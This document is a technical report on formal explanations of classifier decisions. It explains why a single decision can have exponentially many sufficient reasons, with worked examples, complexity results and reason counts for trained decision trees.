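# Why one classifier decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, and what to report instead

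## What counts as a sufficient reason for a classifier's decision?

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into "grant" and "refuse", or images of handwritten digits into the numbers 0 to 9. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain why a classifier put a particular input in its class. Many of its best-known methods are approximate. They sample inputs near the one in question and fit a simpler model to the classifier's outputs there. Formal explainability, a smaller branch, treats the classifier as a mathematical function and looks for explanations that hold without exception. Its central concept is the sufficient reason, a set of the input's features that is enough to guarantee the decision but would not be if any feature were removed. A decision can have several sufficient reasons, sometimes exponentially many, so someone who asks for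 "the" reason may get whichever one the software found.

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, describe a college's classifier that admits every applicant who passed the entrance exam and also meets at least one of three conditions: an earlier application, a high grade average, or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not high. The classifier admits him, and there are two sufficient reasons for its decision. One is that he passed the exam and has applied before, and the other is that he passed the exam and has work experience. Either pair of facts guarantees his admission, regardless of the rest of his application.

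### Definitions

A classifier κ takes n features, numbered 1 to n, and assigns a class to every combination of their values. Each feature has a domain, the set of values it can take, such as on or off for a pixel or a range of numbers for an income. An instance is an input v = (v₁, …, vₙ) whose classification is to be explained, together with its class c = κ(v).

A set S of features is a *sufficient set* for the instance when the following holds, as Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva put it in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) in slightly different notation:

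> for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in S, then κ(x) = c.

The phrase "for every input" means that the features outside S may take any values in their domains, in any combination, including combinations that nobody has observed. If even one combination changes the class, S is not sufficient. This is much stricter than the condition for an "anchor", a popular kind of explanation that only requires the class to stay the same with high probability when the other features vary. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports the common complaint that guarantees over the whole input space can make explanations too large to be informative.

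The set of all n features is always sufficient, because only the instance itself matches the instance on every feature. Adding features to a sufficient set also keeps it sufficient, because fixing more values can't introduce an instance with a different decision. But telling an applicant that the decision followed from everything on the form is uninformative, even though it is true. A *sufficient reason* is therefore defined as a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any one feature is removed. Every decision has at least one, which can be found by starting with the full set and removing features until no more can be removed without losing sufficiency. If the classifier gives the same answer for every instance, this process ends with the empty set.

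A reason can consist of features that are absent or switched off. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva use a classifier with three on/off features. It assigns class 1 if features 1 and 2 are both on, or if feature 3 is on. The instance (1,0,0) gets class 0, and its only sufficient reason is {2,3}, the two features that are off.

A *shortest reason* is a sufficient reason with the fewest features of any sufficient reason for that decision. This is a stronger condition than needing every feature in the set. For example, a set of nine features may stop guaranteeing the decision if any one is removed, while a different set of four also guarantees it.

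A sufficient reason explains why the classifier chose a class, while a *contrastive explanation* explains why it didn't choose another. A contrastive explanation is a set of features that can change the decision when only those features are altered, and no smaller part of the set can do so. It takes only one input that gets a different class and matches the instance on every feature outside the set. Greg has two contrastive explanations: the exam result alone, and the pair "has applied before" and "has work experience". The second is a pair because, with the same exam result, he would have been turned away only if he lacked both.

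### The orchid tree

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, work with a toy classifier that separates Cattleya orchids from other orchids. It is a decision tree, which looks at one feature at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf marked with a class. There are four yes/no features:

1. the plant has fragrant flowers;
2. it has one or two leaves;
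3. it has large flowers;
4. it is sympodial, meaning that it spreads sideways by new shoots.

Combining the tree's branches shows that the class is 1 (Cattleya) exactly when feature 4 is on and either feature 1 is on or features 2 and 3 are both on.

The instance (1,1,1,1) is a plant with all four features. Its path through the tree tests every feature, so an explanation read from the path would list all four, which is more than the decision needs. The set {1,4} is sufficient because a fragrant sympodial orchid gets class 1 whatever its leaves and flower size. The set {2,3,4} is also sufficient, with or without fragrance. Neither set stays sufficient if any feature is removed. There are no other sufficient reasons, because any sufficient set must contain feature 4 and either feature 1 or both 2 and 3. The shortest reason is {1,4}.

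The contrastive explanations are {4}, {1,2} and {1,3}. Switching off feature 4 gives (1,1,1,0), switching off 1 and 2 gives (0,0,1,1), and switching off 1 and 3 gives (0,1,0,1), all of which have class 0. Switching off only feature 1 does not change the class, because 2 and 3 are still on, and neither does switching off only 2 and 3, because 1 is still on.

### Why the two families determine each other

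The two families of sets have an exact relationship, which is defined through hitting sets. A *hitting set* for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each set in the collection. It is minimal if removing any one of its members means it is no longer a hitting set.

The contrastive explanations are {4}, {1,2} and {1,3}. A hitting set must contain feature 4, the only member of {4}. It must also contain a feature from {1,2} and one from {1,3}, so it needs either feature 1 or both 2 and 3. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {1,4} and {2,3,4}, which are the two sufficient reasons. The minimal hitting sets of these two reasons are, in turn, the contrastive explanations. Feature 4 is in both reasons, so {4} is a minimal hitting set. A hitting set without 4 needs feature 1 for the first reason and either 2 or 3 for the second, which gives {1,2} and {1,3}.

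For any classifier with finitely many features, a set S of features is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If S is not sufficient, some input agrees with the instance on S but gets another class. Changing features outside S can therefore change the decision, so some contrastive explanation lies wholly outside S. Conversely, if a contrastive explanation lies wholly outside S, changing its features can change the class while S stays fixed, so S is not sufficient. The sufficient reasons are therefore the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation. By the same reasoning with the roles exchanged, changing a set of features can change the decision exactly when that set shares a feature with every sufficient reason.

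Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved the result in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) by adapting a theorem that Raymond Reiter found in the 1980s for diagnosing faulty systems. They treat the instance's feature values as a list of statements and add the claim that the classifier outputs some other class, which contradicts the list. A sufficient reason is then a minimal subset of the list that still contradicts the claim, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal subset whose removal resolves the contradiction. A subset is minimal here if no smaller subset of it would do the same.

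### What different papers call these sets

Sufficient reasons are based on prime implicants. A prime implicant of a logical formula is a combination of conditions that guarantees the formula is true, but would no longer do so if any condition were removed. Willard Quine and Edward McCluskey used prime implicants in the 1950s to simplify logical formulas. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, applied them to single decisions by keeping only those that the instance satisfies, which they called PI-explanations. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, derived the same sets through abduction, the search for hypotheses that would entail an observation. This is the source of the name "abductive explanation", which later papers shorten to AXp. Darwiche and Hirth then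 adopted the term "sufficient reason". Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, also call contrastive explanations "necessary reasons".

Synonyms cause little confusion, but the word "minimal" causes more because it has two meanings in this literature. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, call a sufficient set *minimal* if it contains no smaller sufficient set and *minimum* if no sufficient set has fewer features. Audemard and colleagues reserve "minimal sufficient reason" for the sets with the fewest features. On the orchid tree, {2,3,4} is therefore minimal in Arenas and colleagues' sense but not in Audemard and colleagues'. A single paper can also mix the two senses. Shih and colleagues introduce PI-explanations as answers to a question about the "smallest subset" of features,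 but their formal definition only requires that a PI-explanation contain no smaller sufficient set. In one of their own examples, a student's admission has three PI-explanations, one with two features and two with three.

"Sufficient reason" also has a looser use. Arenas and colleagues, Bassan and colleagues, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) apply it to any sufficient set, even one with superfluous features. A theorem about "sufficient reasons" in one of those papers may therefore cover more sets than it would under Darwiche and Hirth's definition. From here on, this report uses the strict definition, in which a sufficient *set* may contain superfluous features, a sufficient *reason* contains none, and a *shortest* reason has the fewest features.

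### Finding one reason by deletion

The standard way to compute a sufficient reason is to start from all n features and try to get rid of them one at a time. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva gave the procedure for any model that a logic solver can handle:

1. Take the next feature out of the current set.
2. Ask a checker whether the remaining set is still sufficient. The checker is a logic solver or neural-network verifier, and it searches for an input that agrees with the instance on the remaining features but gets another class.
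3. If no such input exists, leave the feature out for good. If one exists, put the feature back for good.
4. Stop when every feature has had its turn.

The procedure makes n calls to the checker. A feature that had to stay early on cannot become superfluous after others are removed, because if the guarantee failed without feature j while many other features were still in place, it also fails without j when fewer are in place. So to confirm that a sufficient set has no superfluous feature, it is enough to test removing each feature on its own, rather than checking all the set's subsets, as Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) point out in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*.

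On the orchid tree with the instance (1,1,1,1), two different orders run as follows.

| Turn | Order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Order 4, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | {2,3,4} is sufficient: 1 goes | {1,2,3} fails at (1,1,1,0): 4 stays |
| Second | {3,4} fails at (0,0,1,1): 2 stays | {1,2,4} is sufficient: 3 goes |
| Third | {2,4} fails at (0,1,0,1): 3 stays | {1,4} is sufficient: 2 goes |
| Fourth | {2,3} fails at (1,1,1,0): 4 stays | {4} fails at (0,0,0,1): 1 stays |
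| Result | {2,3,4} | {1,4} |

The classifier, the instance and the procedure are the same in both columns. The outcome depends on whether the procedure tries feature 1 before both 2 and 3. If it does, it removes 1 and has to keep 2 and 3. Of the 24 possible orders, 8 lead to {2,3,4} and 16 to {1,4}. More generally, each sufficient reason for a decision can be reached by at least one order, because if the procedure tries the features outside that reason first, it removes them all. If a program tries the features in the order of the columns in a data file, that order determines which explanation it returns.

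The procedure also depends on the strict "for every input" requirement. Arenas and colleagues studied a relaxed version, in which a set of features counts as sufficient if at least a chosen fraction of the inputs that match the original on those features get the same class. They built a decision tree with three features and set the fraction at five eighths. The full set and the empty set both pass, but removing any single feature from the full set makes it fail. Deleting features one at a time would therefore stop immediately and return all three, although none is needed.

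### How hard the computations are

For a decision tree, the checker follows both branches wherever the tree tests a free feature and looks for a reachable leaf of another class. This check is quick enough that finding one sufficient reason takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the tree and the instance. Other questions about reasons are harder, and three terms from complexity theory describe how much harder.

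Finding a shortest reason for a decision tree is *NP-hard*, according to a 2020 result by Pablo Barceló and co-authors that Bassan and colleagues cite. This means that a polynomial-time method for finding one would yield a polynomial-time method for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check, which is impossible unless P = NP.

Finding the shortest reason for a neural network's decision belongs to the *second level of the polynomial hierarchy*, according to the same 2020 work. Problems at this level ask whether some choice works against every possible response. Here the choice is a small set of features, and the responses are all the ways of filling in the others. Computer scientists expect the hardest problems at this level to stay hard even with a perfect solver for NP problems. For a decision tree, it is easy to check whether a given set of features guarantees the decision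 however the others are filled in, so the problem drops to NP.

A problem is *#P-hard* (pronounced "sharp P") if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Counting can be hard even when finding one solution is easy. For example, if a formula joins pairs of conditions with "or" and contains no "not", making every condition true satisfies it, but counting its satisfying assignments is #P-hard.

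## How does redundant evidence multiply the reasons?

Two features are enough to give a decision more than one sufficient reason. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, use a classifier that outputs class 1 when feature A or feature B is on. If both are on, {A} and {B} are each a sufficient reason, because either feature alone guarantees the decision. The only contrastive explanation is {A,B}, because both features must be switched off to change the class.

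A third interchangeable feature would add only one more reason, and so would a fourth. The number of reasons grows quickly when a decision requires several conditions at once and the instance meets each of them in more than one way. Suppose class 1 requires "A or B" and also "C or D", and all four features are on. Each sufficient reason then contains one feature from each pair, which gives four reasons: {A,C}, {A,D}, {B,C} and {B,D}.

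The same argument works for m groups of r features each. Suppose the classifier assigns class 1 exactly when every group has at least one feature on, and the instance has all its features on. A sufficient set must include a feature from every group, because otherwise a whole group could be off. One feature per group is enough, and any more would be unnecessary, so each reason consists of exactly one feature from each group. With r choices in each of m groups, there are rᵐ reasons.

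*On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (de Colnet and Marquis, 2023) gives the general rule. If two conditions share no features, the reasons for both holding are exactly the combinations of one reason for the first and one reason for the second, so the number of reasons for both is the product of the numbers for each.

There are only m contrastive explanations, each with r features, because losing class 1 requires switching off one entire group. This fits the hitting-set relationship that Ignatiev and colleagues proved, since m disjoint sets of r features have rᵐ minimal hitting sets, one for each way of picking one feature from every set.

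### The ten-group example

Suppose an image has thirty on/off pixels in ten groups of three. A classifier assigns class 1 when every group has at least one lit pixel, and all thirty are lit in the instance being explained. Each sufficient reason consists of one pixel from every group, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of them. All of them have ten pixels, so asking for a shortest reason doesn't narrow the choice. The contrastive explanations are the ten groups.

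Up to three of the reasons can share no pixels with one another. For example, one can consist of the first pixel of every group, another of the second, and another of the third. A fourth reason would have to reuse a pixel from each group.

The deletion procedure removes pixels from a group until only one is left and then has to keep that one. It therefore returns whichever pixel of each group comes last in the order. If the order is random, all 59,049 reasons are equally likely.

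The number of reasons depends on the instance as well as the classifier. A dark pixel doesn't help guarantee class 1, so each group offers as many choices as it has lit pixels, and the number of reasons is the product of these counts over the ten groups. Switching off one pixel of the all-lit image leaves 2 × 3⁹ = 39,366 reasons, while an image with exactly one lit pixel in each group has only one.

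The all-lit image, with 59,049 reasons, is the extreme case. A group of three pixels has seven possible patterns with at least one pixel lit, and together those patterns contain twelve lit pixels. The average number of reasons over all images in class 1 is therefore (12/7)¹⁰, or about 219, which is still a lot for one decision. With twenty groups instead of ten, the all-lit image would have sixty pixels and about 3.5 billion reasons.

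Merging reasons cannot shorten the list if the result still has to be an "or" of "and"s. *Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) points this out for k groups of k features, and the same argument covers ten groups of three. In any formula of this form for class 1, at least one "and" must be true of an image with exactly one lit pixel in each group. That "and" must require all ten lit pixels to be on. If it left one out, that pixel's group could go dark while the "and" stayed true, and the formula would wrongly put the image in class 1. There are 59,049 such images, and each needs its own "and".

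### Why groups of three give the most reasons

With thirty pixels and equal groups, the possible group sizes give these numbers for the all-lit image:

| Pixels in each group | Contrastive explanations | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | 32,768 |
| 3 | 10 | 59,049 |
| 5 | 6 | 15,625 |
| 6 | 5 | 7,776 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 2 | 225 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 |

Larger groups offer more choices per group, but there are fewer groups to multiply together. For n features in groups of r, the number of reasons is r^(n/r), which is largest when r^(1/r) is largest. That value is about 1.414 for groups of two or four, 1.442 for groups of three and 1.380 for groups of five. Three is therefore the whole number that gives the most reasons. If r could be any number, the maximum would be at e, about 2.718.

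Unequal groups don't give more choices either. Splitting a group of r pixels into a pair and a remainder increases the product of the group sizes whenever r is greater than 4, since 2 × (r − 2) is then greater than r. A group of four contributes the same factor as two pairs. Three pairs give 8 choices, while the same six pixels in two groups of three give 9. A lone pixel contributes a factor of 1, so moving it into any other group increases the product. These exchanges always lead to groups of three when the number of pixels is a multiple of three.

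One can limit the length of the reasons instead of fixing the number of features. Cooper and colleagues consider classifiers with on/off features for which every decision, in either class, has a reason with at most k features. They prove that each class then has at most kᵏ such reasons across all its instances, however many features the classifier has.

The proof starts from the fact that a reason for class 1 and a reason for class 0 must disagree about some feature, since otherwise a single input could satisfy both. If a reason for class 0 has at most k features, every reason for class 1 must contain the opposite value of one of them, so at least 1/k of the class 1 reasons contain the same opposite value. With that value fixed, the same argument applies to the reasons that share it. After k rounds, at least 1/kᵏ of the original reasons agree on k feature values. Since each has at most k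 features, they are all the same reason, so there were at most kᵏ class 1 reasons.

The limit is exact, because k groups of k features reach it. But it is low only when k is very small, since it allows 4 reasons for k = 2 and 27 for k = 3, but ten billion for k = 10.

### Adding a pixel that decides alone

A variant of the ten-group example adds one pixel, s. The class is now 1 if s is lit or if every group has a lit pixel, and the instance has all thirty-one pixels lit. The set {s} is a sufficient reason, and no other sufficient reason includes s, because s alone is enough. The earlier 59,049 reasons still hold, so the total is 59,050.

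So the counts of sufficient reasons add across "or" and multiply across "and", as long as the parts share no features and the instance satisfies them all. The counts of contrastive explanations multiply across "or" and add across "and". Changing the decision from class 1 now requires switching off s and one whole group, so there are 1 × 10 contrastive explanations with four pixels each. The same rules give the orchid tree's counts. Its class 1 requires feature 4 and either feature 1 or both 2 and 3, so there are 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 sufficient reasons and 1 + (1 × 2) = 3 contrastive explanations.

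Although {s} is only one reason among 59,050, deletion in a random order finds it about 59 per cent of the time. While s is in place, the procedure can remove every other pixel it tries. When the procedure reaches s, it must keep s if at least one of the ten groups has already lost all three of its pixels, and it then removes everything else. The procedure always returns {s} if it tries s last, and never does if it tries s first.

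### Threshold rules

In the ten-group example, the ten contrastive explanations are a short substitute for the long list of reasons. Rules that count features don't provide such a short substitute. The smallest interesting case is "at least 2 of 3", an example from Huang and colleagues. With all three features on, any two of them guarantee the decision, so the reasons are {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}. The contrastive explanations are the same three sets, because switching off any two features leaves only one on.

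C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If the rule is "at least t of n" and all n features are on, any t features form a reason, so there are C(n,t) reasons. Changing the decision requires switching off n − t + 1 features, which leaves t − 1 on. There are C(n,t−1) ways to choose which features stay on, so there are C(n,t−1) contrastive explanations.

When all twenty features are on, even a rule as simple as "at least 10 of 20" gives 184,756 sufficient reasons with ten features each and 167,960 contrastive explanations with eleven features each.

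"At least 1 of 20" behaves like a plain "or", with twenty reasons and one contrastive explanation, while "at least 20 of 20" behaves like a plain "and", with one reason and twenty contrastive explanations. Thresholds in the middle have far more of both because any feature can replace any other, whereas in the ten-group example a pixel can replace only the other two in its group.

Here, too, the number of reasons falls quickly as the instance has less redundant evidence. If fifteen of the twenty features are on, the decision has C(15,10) = 3,003 reasons. With twelve on it has 66, and with exactly ten on it has one. Cooper and Amgoud show that, besides redundancy in the classifier's rule, a known dependency between features can also produce a similarly large number of reasons, even for a classifier that tests a single feature.

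### The most reasons that one decision can have

No sufficient reason contains another, because the larger one would then have a superfluous feature. This alone limits how many there can be. Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that a collection of subsets of n things, in which no subset contains another, has at most C(n, n/2) members, with n/2 rounded down if n is odd.

The deletion procedure gives a short proof that a decision can't have more than C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) sufficient reasons. The procedure can try the n features in n! orders, and each order leads to exactly one reason. If a reason has k features, every order that tries the other n − k features first leads to it. There are (n − k)! × k! such orders, which is 1/C(n, k) of the total. C(n, k) is largest when k = ⌊n/2⌋, so each reason accounts for at least 1/C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) of the orders. These shares can't add up to more than 1, which gives the bound.

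A threshold rule reaches this ceiling. With twenty features, no classifier can give a decision more reasons than "at least 10 of 20" does. With thirty features the ceiling is 155,117,520, about 2,600 times the number in the ten-group example. The argument holds whatever values the features can take, so it covers incomes and ages as well as pixels. It also applies to contrastive explanations, since none of them contains another either.

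The ceiling applies to a single decision. A whole classifier can have many more prime implicants, because different instances satisfy different ones. De Colnet and Marquis cite a 1970s result that some functions of n on/off features have on the order of 3ⁿ/n prime implicants.

A classifier can have many prime implicants even when each of its decisions has only one sufficient reason. A parity classifier, which outputs 1 when an even number of its features are on, is an extreme example. With twenty features, class 1 has 524,288 prime implicants. But flipping any single feature changes the class, so no feature is redundant, and the only sufficient reason for each decision contains all twenty features.

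### Shallow decision trees

Decision trees, despite their reputation for being easy to interpret, can give an instance exponentially many sufficient reasons, even when they are shallow and test only a few features per decision. Audemard and colleagues prove this by constructing a tree with n features and depth log₂(n + 1), where depth is the number of features tested on the longest path. An instance can have at least (3/2)^((n+1)/2) sufficient reasons, rounded down, under this tree.

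The tree is complete, so every path has the same length, and every branching point tests a different feature. "Off" leads left and "on" leads right. Each feature in the bottom row leads to class 0 if it is off and class 1 if it is on. The instance has every feature on.

With three features, the tree tests feature 1 first, then feature 2 if feature 1 is off or feature 3 if it is on. One reason is {1,3}, the features tested on the instance's path. The other is {2,3}. If features 2 and 3 are both on, it doesn't matter which one the tree tests, so feature 1 can take either value.

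The same choice arises at every level. Suppose the left and right subtrees each have *a* sufficient reasons for the instance. A sufficient reason for the whole tree can combine the top feature with a reason for the right subtree, which gives *a* possibilities. Or it can omit the top feature and combine a reason for each subtree, which gives *a* × *a*. Adding a level therefore turns *a* reasons into *a*² + *a*.

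| Depth | Features | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 15 | 42 | 8 |
| 5 | 31 | 1,806 | 16 |
| 6 | 63 | 3,263,442 | 32 |

The bound in the theorem is a rounded-down version of this growth. For 31 features it comes to 656, compared with the actual 1,806.

The redundant evidence in this tree lies in branches that the instance never enters. At depth 5, the classifier tests only five of the instance's features, and those five form a sufficient reason. The other 26 features add to the number of sufficient reasons because they would have led to the same class if the instance had taken other branches. At the other extreme, a sufficient reason can consist of the sixteen features in the bottom row and leave all the upper features free.

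Audemard and colleagues state the bound for every instance, but it fails for some. The step from a to a² + a requires both subtrees to give the instance the same class. In the three-feature tree, the instance (0,1,0) gets class 1 through feature 2, but the other branch would have given it class 0, so it has only one reason, {1,2}. The bound does hold for instances such as the one with every feature on, which is enough to show that a shallow tree can produce exponentially many reasons.

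The number of contrastive explanations stays manageable because each leaf of the other class yields at most one, consisting of the features that would have to change for the instance to reach that leaf. Audemard and colleagues use this bound to list all of them in polynomial time for any decision tree.

### An "or" of "and"s

Swapping "and" with "or" in the rule for a decision swaps the number of sufficient reasons with the number of contrastive explanations. For example, the ten-group classifier assigns class 0 to the image with all thirty pixels dark. The rule for class 0 is that at least one group is entirely dark, which is an "or" of ten "and"s. Any one dark group guarantees the decision, so there are ten sufficient reasons with three pixels each. Moving the image into class 1 requires lighting a pixel in every group, which gives 59,049 contrastive explanations with ten pixels each. Even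 for the same classifier, whether "why class 0?" or "why not class 0?" has a short answer depends on the image.

Suppose a rule is an "or" of "and"s in which every condition requires a feature to be on. The reasons for class 1 are then the "and"s that the instance satisfies, except any that contain a smaller one. If a set of features contains no complete "and", switching off every feature outside the set makes every "and" false, so the set isn't sufficient. The number of reasons therefore can't exceed the number of "and"s in the rule.

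This fails when some conditions require a feature to be on and others require the same feature to be off. Any decision tree is equivalent to an "or" of "and"s, with one "and" for each path to class 1. For the three-feature tree, the rule is "1 is off and 2 is on, or 1 is on and 3 is on". The instance with all features on satisfies only the second "and", but {2,3} is also a sufficient reason, because when features 2 and 3 are on, the rule holds whether feature 1 is on or off. In the tree with 31 features, the rule has sixteen "and"s, and the instance satisfies exactly one of them but has 1,806 sufficient reasons.

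## How many reasons do trained models give?

The examples so far use artificial classifiers, which can be designed to have many reasons. Audemard and colleagues also counted the reasons for decisions by trees that a standard algorithm had learned from real data. Some decisions had only a handful of reasons, while others had more than 10²⁵.

### Counts for decision trees

The experiments used 90 public datasets on subjects such as bank loans, criminal reoffending, spam and handwritten digits. For each dataset, the CART algorithm from the scikit-learn library trained ten decision trees, with a different tenth of the data held out each time. It ran at its default settings, which do not limit a tree's depth. For each tree, a program then counted the sufficient reasons for the decisions on up to 100 instances drawn at random from that tree's held-out data, with a limit of 100 seconds per instance.

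The paper gives figures for twelve of the 90 datasets. These twelve all have many instances or many features, so the other datasets may well have lower counts. "Tests" in the table is the number of different yes/no conditions in a tree, averaged over the ten trees.

| Dataset | Tests | Reasons, median | Reasons, largest count | Contrastive explanations, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compas | 46 | 16 | 444 | 13 |
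| contraceptive | 89 | 20.5 | 4,272 | 21 |
| farm-ads | 265 | 1,177.5 | 921,895,392 | 59 |
| recidivism | 148 | 10,387 | 9,734,080 | 54 |
| spambase | 265 | 15,712 | 2,535,069,312 | 50 |
| christine | 426 | 63,108 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 71 |
| mnist49 | 268 | 7,392,384 | 7.2 × 10¹⁴ | 61 |
| mnist38 | 251 | 14,849,376 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 62 |
| lending loan | 1,131 | 4.6 × 10¹⁴ | 9.4 × 10³⁰ | 157 |
| bank | 978 | not reported | over 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 150 |
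| bank marketing | 1,433 | not reported | over 7.4 × 10²¹ | 189 |
| adult | 2,975 | not reported | over 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 201 |

In compas, a dataset about criminal defendants, a typical decision has few enough reasons for a person to read them all. The two MNIST datasets contain small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The median image has over seven million reasons when the tree distinguishes 4s from 9s, and nearly fifteen million when it distinguishes 3s from 8s. One digit image in the paper has 482,185,073,664 reasons.

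That last number equals 2¹⁰ × 3⁴ × 7 × 830,483. We would expect this many factors of two and three if forming a reason for the image involved a series of separate choices between two or three features, as in the ten-group example, but the factors alone can't prove that it does.

Counts also vary widely within a dataset. In farm-ads the median is about 1,200 and the largest count is over 900 million.

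A bigger tree doesn't necessarily have more reasons. The recidivism trees average about 13,800 nodes, the most of any dataset in the table, compared with only about 540 for mnist49, but their largest count of reasons is under ten million. The number of different tests is a better but still rough guide. The farm-ads and mnist49 trees have almost the same number of tests, but their median counts of reasons differ by a factor of about 6,000.

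The program finished every count for 87 of the 90 datasets. It ran out of time on 336 of 1,000 instances for bank, 203 for adult and 150 for bank marketing. The table therefore has no medians for these three, and their largest counts are only lower bounds, because the unfinished instances may have even more reasons.

Contrastive explanations stayed manageable throughout, and no instance in these twelve datasets had more than 470.

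### Counting reasons without listing them

Audemard and colleagues turn the problem into counting the solutions of a logical formula, because no program could produce 482 billion reasons one at a time within 100 seconds. The orchid tree, with the instance (1,1,1,1), is small enough to work through by hand.

1. Write a clause for every leaf of the other class. A clause is a list of conditions of which at least one must hold, and here it states what keeps an input out of that leaf. The orchid tree has seven leaves with class 0, so there are seven clauses. One of them is "feature 1 is on, or feature 2 is off, or feature 3 is on".
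2. Remove every condition that the instance doesn't meet. The clause just quoted loses "feature 2 is off" and becomes {1,3}. The seven clauses become {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3,4}, {2,4}, {3,4} and {4}. Any clause that contains a smaller one is redundant, which leaves {1,2}, {1,3} and {4}. These are the contrastive explanations.
3. Translate the clauses into a formula that has exactly one solution for each reason.
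4. Compile that formula into a form in which counting is easy, and count.

The third step is necessary because the clauses alone define only sufficient sets. Five sets of features share a member with each of {1,2}, {1,3} and {4}, but only {1,4} and {2,3,4} are reasons. The translated formula has to rule out the other three, {1,2,4}, {1,3,4} and {1,2,3,4}, because they contain superfluous features. A feature is needed only if some clause contains it and no other member of the set. In {1,2,4}, feature 2 is superfluous because its only clause is {1,2} and feature 1 is also in the set. The translation adapts a 2014 method by Said Jabbour and co-authors for listing prime implicants.

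The fourth step uses a program called D4, which rewrites the formula as a circuit of "and"s and "or"s. The parts joined by an "and" share no variables, and the alternatives joined by an "or" can never both be true. Solution counts therefore multiply at each "and" and add at each "or", apart from an adjustment for variables that one alternative leaves out. For the all-lit image in the ten-group example, such a circuit can have ten separate parts with three solutions each, which gives 3^10 = 59,049 reasons without listing any of them.

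The circuit can become too large, because its size is exponential in the size of the tree in the worst case. Even so, the median time was under a second for every dataset except the three with time-outs.

### The count depends on what counts as a feature

The features in these counts are the tests that CART selected during training, such as whether a person's age is above some threshold, rather than the columns of the dataset or the pixels of the image. Many tests can come from one column, and each counts as a separate feature.

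Treating each test as a separate feature can greatly increase the number of reasons. The adult dataset contains census records, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. It has only fourteen columns, from which the trees made an average of 2,975 tests. If the columns were the features, Sperner's theorem would allow at most 3,432 reasons for any decision. With the tests as features, the same trees' decisions about some people had more than 10²⁵ reasons. Using tests as features also means that a reason has to hold for impossible people, such as someone who is over 50 but not over 40.

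The ten-group example shows the same effect without thresholds. Suppose each group of three pixels is one feature, a "patch" with eight possible patterns. The all-lit image then has a single reason, which contains all ten patches, because any patch left out could go dark and change the class. If the same thirty pixels are instead divided into three patches of ten, each with one pixel from every group, any one of these patches guarantees class 1, so there are three reasons. For the same classifier and image, the number of reasons is 59,049, 1 or 3, depending on how the pixels are divided into features.

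Merging pixels into patches cannot increase the number of reasons. The pixels in any patch-level reason form a sufficient set, so they contain some pixel-level reason R. The patches that touch R are already sufficient, so the patch-level reason can't include any others. Every patch-level reason is therefore the set of patches touching some pixel-level reason, and several pixel-level reasons may give the same set.

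A count like "this image has 482 billion reasons" is only meaningful together with the list of features. Counts from different studies aren't comparable if one study uses thresholds as features and another uses patches, even for the same images.

### Regions found by masking in deep image classifiers

The counting method for trees relies on a list of leaves, which a deep neural network doesn't have. Even finding one reason takes a lot of computation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) explains that proving a set of features sufficient is computationally hard for a neural network, and that finding a reason takes a number of such proofs proportional to the number of features. To reduce this work, the paper runs the checks on a smaller, simplified network that outputs a range containing the original network's output. Exact counts for large image classifiers are still infeasible.

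Researchers who study these classifiers usually look for small sufficient regions of an image by masking. They keep one region, cover the rest with black, a blur or an average value, and run the network on the masked image. The region counts as sufficient if the network still predicts the same class or, in stricter versions, keeps most of its original confidence.

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to text, DNA and images. Their procedure hides the least important features one by one, then uses the last ones left to build a small set that supports the decision on its own. It removes that set and repeats the process until the remaining features no longer support the decision. For a network that judged beer reviews, it usually found one or two sets of words per review. For networks that predicted whether a protein would bind to a stretch of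 DNA, it generally found only one set.

These sets can't overlap, because the procedure removes each one before it looks for the next. One purpose of this is to keep the number of sets small. On the all-lit image in the ten-group example, the procedure would find exactly three sets, although there are 59,049 reasons. With the rule "at least 11 of 20" and all twenty features on, it would find only one of the 167,960 reasons, because any two sets of eleven must overlap. Finding only one or two separate sets is therefore no evidence that a decision has few reasons.

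*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) divided each photograph into a grid of 49 patches, because searching over single pixels would have taken too much computation. It used the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet and required a region to preserve at least 90 per cent of the network's original confidence. Its beam search builds up a limited number of promising combinations patch by patch, so it can miss regions. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) used the same grid and threshold on 5,000 images and thirteen networks, with no limit on overlap between regions. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) dropped the grid and searched for non-overlapping regions of any shape.

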